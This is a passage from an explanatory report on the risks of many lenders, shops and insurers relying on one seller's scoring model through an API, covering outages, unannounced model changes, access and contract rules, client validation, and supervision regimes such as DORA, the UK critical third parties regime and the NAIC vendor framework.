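
When a seller's API goes down, every client loses its predictions at the same time. A service that is unavailable 0.1 percent of the time is down for almost nine hours a year. If five lenders all use the same seller, none of them can make an automatic decision during those hours. A borrower can almost always find a working lender if the five use different sellers with unrelated outages.

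Most borrowers can wait until the next day for a decision, but a shop has to decide while the customer is at the checkout. Suppose 1,000 shops use the same fraud score, each receives ten orders an hour, and the service fails for three hours. At the average rates for minFraud given earlier, the shops would normally reject about 900 of these 30,000 orders and have staff review another 1,800. If they accept everything, all 2,700 suspicious orders go through unchecked. If they review everything, their staff have almost 17 times as many orders to check as usual. If they refuse everything, they lose three hours of sales.

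A shop can prepare a simple rule for outages, such as holding orders above $200 until the score is available. It can also pay for a second service, but that helps only if the service doesn't depend on the same data bureau, cloud provider or integration partner. The shop also needs to choose a separate cut-off for the second score before an outage.

### When the same score means something new

A model can also change while the service appears to work normally. Suppose a lender approves applicants who score 660 or more. At a score of 660, 4 percent of borrowers default, and the lender loses money on anyone riskier. The odds of repayment double with every 20 points. The seller then updates the model without telling its clients, and every applicant's score rises by 15 points.

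An applicant who now scores 660 would have scored 645 before and has a 6.5 percent chance of default. If 500 of the lender's 10,000 monthly applicants used to score between 645 and 659, the lender now approves all of them, though nobody there has changed anything. About 26 will default, and the lender loses money on the group as a whole. Approvals rise first, which may look like good news, and the defaults appear over the next year or two.

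The new model may rank borrowers at least as well as the old one. The lender's mistake is to keep a cut-off that it chose for a different scale. If scores had fallen by 15 points instead, the lender would have turned away good customers, and so would every other lender that had left its cut-off unchanged.

Commercial APIs change their answers to identical inputs. The audit that Toups and colleagues used sent the same eleven data sets to the same services each year from 2020 to 2022. Between 2020 and 2021, Amazon's service corrected its answers for 303 of the 12,000 texts in the WAIMAI data set. A client that had built a rule around the old answers would have seen different results without changing its own software. The audit did not record what the companies told their customers, and none of the services sold risk scores.

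A client that buys submitted-data scores can watch for model changes by sending the same set of invented orders every week. The scores normally vary somewhat if the seller also uses its own records, as MaxMind does, but a sudden shift across most of the orders suggests a new model. A client that buys file-based scores can't keep the inputs constant, but it can compare different bureaus' scores for the same applicants and look for a change in the usual gap between them.

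Some sellers let clients choose a version of the model, as Experian does with VantageScore, so the formula changes only when the client is ready. Choosing a version would not have prevented the Equifax error, because the fault was in the code that prepared the formula's inputs.

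## What rules should govern access when one model has many clients?

A lender can choose when to move to a new version of VantageScore only because Experian's API allows it. Most of a client's protections likewise depend on what the seller agrees to provide. The seller relies on clients and partners to guard their keys and to be honest about why they want the scores. Access rules divide these responsibilities among sellers, clients and partners. Many of the rules are contract terms, official guidance or drafts, and there is little evidence on how well they work.

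### Who may buy a score, and for what

The oldest working example of such rules is the US Fair Credit Reporting Act of 1970, which lets a credit bureau supply a report on someone only for a permissible purpose. The Act lists these purposes, which include deciding on credit, insurance or a job, reviewing an existing account, and following the consumer's written instructions.

A new car-loan company that wants an account with a credit bureau must identify itself, certify what it wants the reports for, and certify that it will use them for nothing else. The bureau must make a reasonable effort to verify the company's identity and stated uses. If it has reasonable grounds to believe that a report will be used for another purpose, it must refuse to supply it. A reseller must tell the bureau who the end user is and what the report is for, and must collect similar certifications from its own customers.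 Anyone who knowingly obtains a report under false pretences commits a crime.

The vetting rule, meant to keep out false clients, didn't stop criminals from opening accounts at ChoicePoint, but it gave the FTC grounds to penalise the company afterwards. Strict vetting by one company also does little good if a partner sells the same data with looser checks, as Hieu Minh Ngo's case showed.

A certificate of purpose also doesn't limit how many people a client looks up. A lender with 500 applicants a month has no permissible purpose for 50,000 lookups, but each request looks the same to the bureau. The seller can ask new clients how many queries they expect to send and investigate when the real number is much higher. The NSA, CISA and FBI similarly advise sellers of language models to watch for new accounts that immediately run at maximum usage, and for usage out of proportion to the subscription.

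The Fair Credit Reporting Act protects the people whose records a credit bureau holds, but gives much less protection to the seller's model. A mortgage lender can have a permissible purpose for each of 10,000 scores and later use them to train a model that imitates the bureau's. That second use may break the lender's certification, but the bureau would have no way to detect it. Sellers of fraud scores can argue that the Act doesn't apply to them at all, so their rules for access come mainly from contracts.

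### Terms for everyone who holds a key

When a client submits data to be scored, the contract can forbid the client to train a model on the scores, resell them, or use them for decisions the seller has not tested. It can also make the client responsible for having the right to send the data. Experian's *General Terms & Conditions* (2026) for Germany require each side to warrant that it has the licences, consents and approvals it needs to perform its obligations.

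Such terms don't prevent copying. The Chinese developers that the US agencies accused of distilling American models were allegedly breaking the sellers' terms of use. But a clear term lets the seller close an account without proving a break-in, which is useful when every query looks legitimate. A ban on certain uses also needs enforcement. Thomson Reuters prohibited clients from using its database to vet job applicants, but a state agency did so anyway.

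The seller should hold resellers and integration partners to the same terms, because an outsider will look for the partner with the weakest checks. Each partner would have to vet its customers to the seller's standard and identify the customer behind every request. These terms don't bind resellers that the seller never approved. The US agencies describe a grey market of "transfer stations", which relay requests to American language models from places where the sellers don't offer them.

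Tiered access addresses a different problem, that detailed answers help copiers as well as honest clients. A new shop might get dummy scores for test orders and whole-number scores for real ones, up to 2,000 a month. After six months of paying its bills and reporting chargebacks that match its orders, it could get exact scores and numeric explanations. Experian used a simple version of this in an earlier edition of its German terms. A client had to answer information security questions and supply evidence before getting any access, and Experian promised to review the evidence within three working days.

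Tiers probably work best against impostors in a hurry. They would not have hindered Ngo, who paid his bills for about two years. They also can't protect a very simple model, since someone can copy the camera shop's fraud model from four whole-number scores.

Good logs help the seller respond when something goes wrong. For each answer, the seller can record the client, the shop or lender behind a partner's request, the time, the model version and the score. With these records, Equifax could have given each lender a list of affected applicants soon after it found the coding error. But attackers can also use logs, as they did at 700Credit's partner, so the seller should leave keys out of them and store the scored person's details separately.

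Advance notice of model changes keeps lenders from applying an old cut-off to a new scale. In the earlier example, where every score rose by 15 points, a conversion table would have let the lender move its cut-off from 660 to 675 and approve the same people as before. If the seller also ran both versions for a few months, the lender could check the table on its own applicants.

A seller of fraud scores can't give months of notice every time it reacts to a new trick, and a detailed notice might help thieves. It can instead keep the scale fixed when it retrains the model, so that a score of 20 still means a 20 percent chance of fraud, and give long notice only when the scale changes.

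The seller also needs a fair way to cut off a client. Even if every client has its own key, a mistaken suspension can stop an honest lender's business for days. The contract can require the seller to lower the client's query limit first, then call a named contact, and suspend the account only if the client can't explain its traffic. But when someone is stealing records, the seller has to suspend access before asking for an explanation. 700Credit stopped its attackers by disabling the API, which presumably cut off honest dealers too.

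### What a client can check without seeing the formula

A bank remains responsible for its lending decisions even if it can't read the formula behind a score. The main US advice on this is *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), which the Federal Reserve and two other banking agencies issued on April 17 to replace guidance from 2011. The agencies also withdrew a 1997 bulletin on how examiners should assess credit-scoring models, according to Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026).

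The agencies accept that vendors may keep their code, data and methods secret, but they still consider it sound practice for a bank to learn how a vendor's model works, what data its developers used and how well it performs. The bank's own staff or an outside expert should validate the model, generally before the bank first uses it. The bank should then keep comparing the model's predictions with actual outcomes. The agencies also advise banks to consider the combined risk of models that share data or assumptions, which would apply to a lender whose scores all come from one bureau's files.

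A bank can do much of this testing with its own past loans. Suppose a seller states that 4 percent of borrowers who score between 660 and 679 will default. The bank made 1,000 loans to such people, and 60 defaulted instead of the expected 40. If the seller's figure were right, the number of defaults would typically vary by about √(1,000 × 0.04 × 0.96), or 6.2. The 20 extra defaults are more than three times that, so chance is an unlikely explanation. The bank can raise its cut-off or ask the seller what is different about its customers.

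A credit union with only 100 such loans might see six defaults instead of four, which is the same rate but could easily be chance. It would need almost 400 loans in that range for a 6 percent default rate to be two standard deviations above the expected 4 percent. Small lenders therefore can't properly validate a score by themselves, but they could pool their results, perhaps through a trade association. Even a large bank can run this test only on people it approved, because it never learns whether the applicants it refused would have repaid.

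The agencies expect the 2026 guidance to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and they won't criticise a bank merely for not following it. They can still act if a bank manages its models so badly that it breaks the law or engages in unsafe practices. The guidance applies to AI models other than generative AI and AI agents. The 2011 version included an instruction to plan for the loss of a vendor's model, but the new section on vendors omits it.

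A fallback is still worth having and can be cheap. Suppose a lender receives 10,000 applications a month and buys a second company's score for 5 percent of them, at $1 each. For $500 a month, it learns how the second score relates to the first and has a tested cut-off ready if its main seller fails.

The same agencies issued separate guidance on third parties in June 2023. It covers a bank's dealings with a supplier from planning and initial checks to the end of the contract, including the bank's rights to audit the supplier and be told about incidents. If a bank has little bargaining power, the agencies suggest that it consider whether the remaining risk is acceptable, look for another supplier, or negotiate together with other banks.

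With a right to audit, a client can find faults it would never notice in ordinary use, such as the missing ownership check at 700Credit. Experian's earlier German terms let each side verify that the other met the security requirements, and allowed audits of APIs and other internet-connected systems. But a company like 700Credit can't host a separate audit for each of its 18,000 dealers. It makes more sense for one independent tester to examine the API and report to all of them.

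Both sides need a right to prompt notice of incidents. If 700Credit's partner had promptly reported its own break-in, 700Credit could have replaced the stolen credentials before anyone used them to take records. US bank regulators adopted a rule in 2021 that requires certain suppliers to notify banks as soon as possible when a computer-security incident disrupts or degrades their service for four hours or more. It is less clear whether the rule covers scores that arrive on time but are wrong, so a lender should ask for notice of those in its contract.

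### Do supervisors cover the sellers?

Regulators in Europe and the United States have been developing ways to oversee the companies that supply banks and insurers. Most of the suppliers they have chosen to oversee so far provide cloud computing and other general technology.

| Regime | Status | Companies covered | Does it cover sellers of risk scores? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU: Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) | In force. Supervisors published the first list of critical suppliers in November 2025 | 19, mainly cloud, telecoms, data-centre and software companies | No credit bureau is on the list. Bloomberg is, and its products include estimates of companies' default risk |
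| UK: critical third parties regime | In force. Oversight of the first companies began on July 13, 2026 | Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Microsoft and Oracle | No credit bureau or specialist seller of scores |
| US: insurance commissioners' framework | Draft, under discussion in August 2026 | Companies that supply data or models for pricing and underwriting property and casualty insurance | Yes, but registration would be voluntary |

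Since January 2025, DORA has required banks, insurers and other financial firms to manage the risks of relying on technology suppliers, and has let European supervisors oversee critical suppliers directly. In their first annual report under DORA, the supervisors attributed a third of technology failures to third parties (Walker, 2026, *Third parties cause third of ICT failures, Dora report shows*). That supports watching suppliers, although it doesn't show how many of the failures involved scores.

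Morgan Lewis' *DORA* (2025) explains how the supervisors choose critical suppliers. They consider how much damage a large failure would do, how important the supplier's clients are, how heavily the financial sector relies on the supplier, and how easily clients could replace it. They can then examine a critical supplier's security and incident handling, and recommend changes. If the supplier refuses, they can publicise the refusal and, as a last resort, require financial firms to stop using the service.

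A large credit bureau might meet these tests in some countries, but ESMA's *List of designated CTPPs* (2025) does not include one. The closest entries are sellers of financial data and software, such as Bloomberg, LSEG Data and Risk, and Fidelity National Information Services. The supervisors update the list every year. *EU-Aufseher erwarten direkte Finanzaufsicht für KI-Firmen* (Seyfferth, 2026) reported on December 2 that the supervisors expect AI companies to come under direct oversight too. That would matter more to sellers of language models than to credit bureaus.

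How DORA applies to credit bureaus has been unclear. The law covers "digital and data services" that a company provides through technology systems on an ongoing basis, which could describe a score sold through an API. An industry association asked the European Banking Authority (EBA) whether bureaus' services count, according to the EBA's *Services of credit bureaus under DORA*. Another question, in the EBA's *Direct and indirect applicability of DORA*, raised the possibility that some bureaus have to follow DORA as financial firms themselves, because they hold licences to provide account information services.

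In September 2026, the EBA published new guidelines on how banks and payment companies should manage suppliers outside DORA. According to Morrison Foerster's *EBA Publishes Updated Guidelines on Third-Party Risk Management* (2026), these firms should check a supplier before signing, include contract terms on audits and subcontractors, continue to oversee the supplier, and have detailed exit plans for critical services. A bank therefore has to manage its relationship with a credit bureau under either DORA or the guidelines, unless an exclusion applies, such as the guidelines' exclusion for market information services. The guidelines had no effective date when published, and banks will have two years to bring existing contracts for critical services into line.

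In Britain, the Treasury decides which suppliers are critical to the financial system. The FCA's *UK financial regulators to begin overseeing Critical Third Parties announced by Treasury* (2026) names the first four and explains that a failure at one of them could affect many firms or markets at once. In *UK designates four tech firms as critical to financial system* (2026), Linklaters expects more designations over time.

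British credit bureaus are not on the list, but the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) has regulated them directly since 2014 under its consumer credit rules. In 2023 it fined Equifax's British subsidiary about £11 million for failing to protect data the subsidiary had sent to its American parent, which hackers broke into in 2017.

### The American insurance commissioners' plan

The American plan is the only one of the three designed for sellers of data and models. It comes from the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), whose members regulate insurance in each state. NAIC's *12/9/25 Exposure Draft* (2025) would have covered vendors used in any insurance function that directly affects consumers. Foley & Lardner's *NAIC Spring 2026 Meeting* (2026) reports that NAIC's working group then considered narrowing the plan in response to the industry's comments. In March 2026 its members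 agreed to start with a registry for pricing and underwriting, according to NAIC's *Meeting Summary Report* (2026).

The July 2026 version of NAIC's *Regulatory Framework for Third-Party Data and Model Vendors* (2026) covers only property and casualty insurance, such as home and car policies, so it would not yet cover a score for life or health insurance. It would appear to cover a company that sells insurers a credit-based score for setting car premiums.

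A vendor that registers would describe its ownership, its controls, and the purpose, inputs and limits of its models. It would also disclose which insurers had bought them. Every year, a senior leader with the right expertise would have to attest that the controls work and that the products comply with the insurance laws of each state where insurers use them. The vendor would report major changes to a model, including its withdrawal, and regulators could ask for test results and change logs. The working group discussed the draft again on August 12, and NAIC's *Meeting Summary Report* (2026) for that meeting records no adoption.

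Registration is voluntary, but a state may prohibit insurers from using a vendor's product if the vendor refuses to supply information about it.

This threat, like DORA's last resort, is less credible against the largest sellers. If most insurers in the state depend on a product, for example, banning it would leave them without a way to price new policies.

### Sharing signs of abuse

Someone copying a model may look harmless to each seller or reseller if they spread their queries over several. The US agencies therefore recommend that model sellers, cloud companies and API resellers compare what they see. There is some evidence that this helps, since Anthropic used information from other firms to identify the companies behind the campaigns against Claude. Sellers of risk scores could also warn each other about stolen keys and false clients, so that when one bureau caught a front company,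 the others would not have to discover it themselves.

Sharing lists of suspected clients can also spread mistakes. Suppose each of five sellers wrongly suspects one honest client in 100, and these errors are independent. If the sellers act separately, an honest client can almost certainly still buy from at least one of them. If all five refuse anyone on a shared list, an honest client has about a 5 percent chance of losing access to all of them, which could force a small lender to close.

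Sharing evidence of abuse also raises a privacy objection, because the evidence may include IP addresses, payment details and queries containing the names and purchases of people who have done nothing wrong. A seller can usually give a useful warning without the queries. It might share a fingerprint of a stolen key, or a coded version of a payment card number that another seller can match against its own customers. Coding does not make the data anonymous, so the seller would still need a legal basis for sharing it in Europe.

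Competition law is a further obstacle because the sellers are rivals. If they shared lists of their clients and query volumes, each could see whom to approach with a lower price. If they agreed to refuse the same clients, they might also be accused of organising a boycott. The US Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 gave companies temporary protection from antitrust claims when they exchanged signs of cyberattacks. But its definition of a threat excluded conduct that only violated consumer terms of service, and distillation through a paid subscription may fall within that exclusion.

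A sensible arrangement would have an independent body collect the warnings and pass on only what other sellers need to check their own accounts. Each seller would investigate and decide for itself whether to block the client. Warnings would expire after a few months unless renewed, and clients could find out whether they were listed and challenge the entry. This would be slower than automatic blocking, but sellers could still block stolen keys at once, because speed matters in those cases and the legitimate owner wants the key blocked anyway.

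### Regulate the seller, or hold each client responsible?

The insurance industry's main argument against regulating vendors is that the law already holds insurers responsible for the models they use. The American Council of Life Insurers (ACLI) made this argument in *Third-Party Regulatory Framework Exposure* (2026), a comment on the NAIC's December draft. ACLI also doubted that state insurance departments had legal authority over vendors, and warned that small insurers would have the least power to persuade vendors to register. It preferred a voluntary scheme, roughly what the NAIC proposed in July.

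Other trade groups sent similar letters, which the NAIC published with ACLI's. The American Property Casualty Insurance Association expected many vendors to stop serving insurers rather than reveal their methods to state regulators. The American InsurTech Council, whose supporters include more than 120 start-ups and technology developers, predicted that fixed costs would drive out small vendors and leave only a few very large ones. These are forecasts by groups whose members would bear some of the costs, and the July draft dropped several of the provisions they objected to.

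Fixed compliance costs would still weigh most heavily on small providers. If registration and paperwork cost $200,000 a year, they would take 20 percent of a start-up's $1 million revenue but only 0.02 percent of a large company's $1 billion. If the start-up closes, its clients may move to the market leader, so a rule meant to reduce the danger of many firms relying on one model could lead more firms to rely on the same one.

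Leaving all validation to clients duplicates work. Suppose 100 insurers use the same model and each spends $50,000 to validate it. Together they spend $5 million examining one formula, and the seller answers the same questions 100 times. If a regulator or independent laboratory examined the formula once for $300,000 and each insurer spent $5,000 to test it on its own customers, the total would be $800,000. Small insurers would gain the most, because they have the fewest cases to test and the least influence over the seller.

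A central examination can't replace the clients' own tests, since a model that works well for drivers in general may work badly for an insurer that specialises in taxis. Some people will be tempted to rely on it anyway. AHIP, which represents health insurers, wanted insurers to be able to rely on a vendor's attestation that it had registered. Morgan Lewis expects suppliers under DORA to argue that direct oversight should reassure their clients, which could make the suppliers less willing to grant audit rights. Lewis Silkin's *UK designates first technology providers under the Critical Third Parties regime* (2026) warns British firms not to treat a designation as a substitute for managing their own risks. The NAIC also keeps insurers fully responsible.

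Direct supervision doesn't prevent every failure. The CFPB had been able to examine the larger American credit bureaus since 2012, but Equifax still sent out wrong scores for three weeks in 2022. Lenders were each responsible for their own decisions, yet they had little chance of noticing the error. The CFPB could at least investigate the cause, which no client could do.

The better rule is to give each duty to the company that can carry it out. Only the seller can check its formula and the code that prepares the inputs, warn of changes, and stop one client from reading another's records, and only the client knows its own customers, the cut-off it applies and what it does with a score. If a lender uses a score against the seller's warning, the lender should be responsible. If the seller's code is wrong, the lender should not have to show whether it could have found the fault.

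Exemptions can protect small sellers, but they have to match the risk. The American InsurTech Council suggested exempting vendors that serve only five to ten insurers. This makes sense for governance reports, because a faulty model would affect few firms. The council also proposed exempting vendors that hold a recognised security certificate. Such a certificate is little evidence that a score is accurate or fair, so it should exempt a vendor only from the security checks. Basic security duties should apply to companies of every size, because a small firm with valid credentials can expose far more people than it serves, as 700Credit's partner did.
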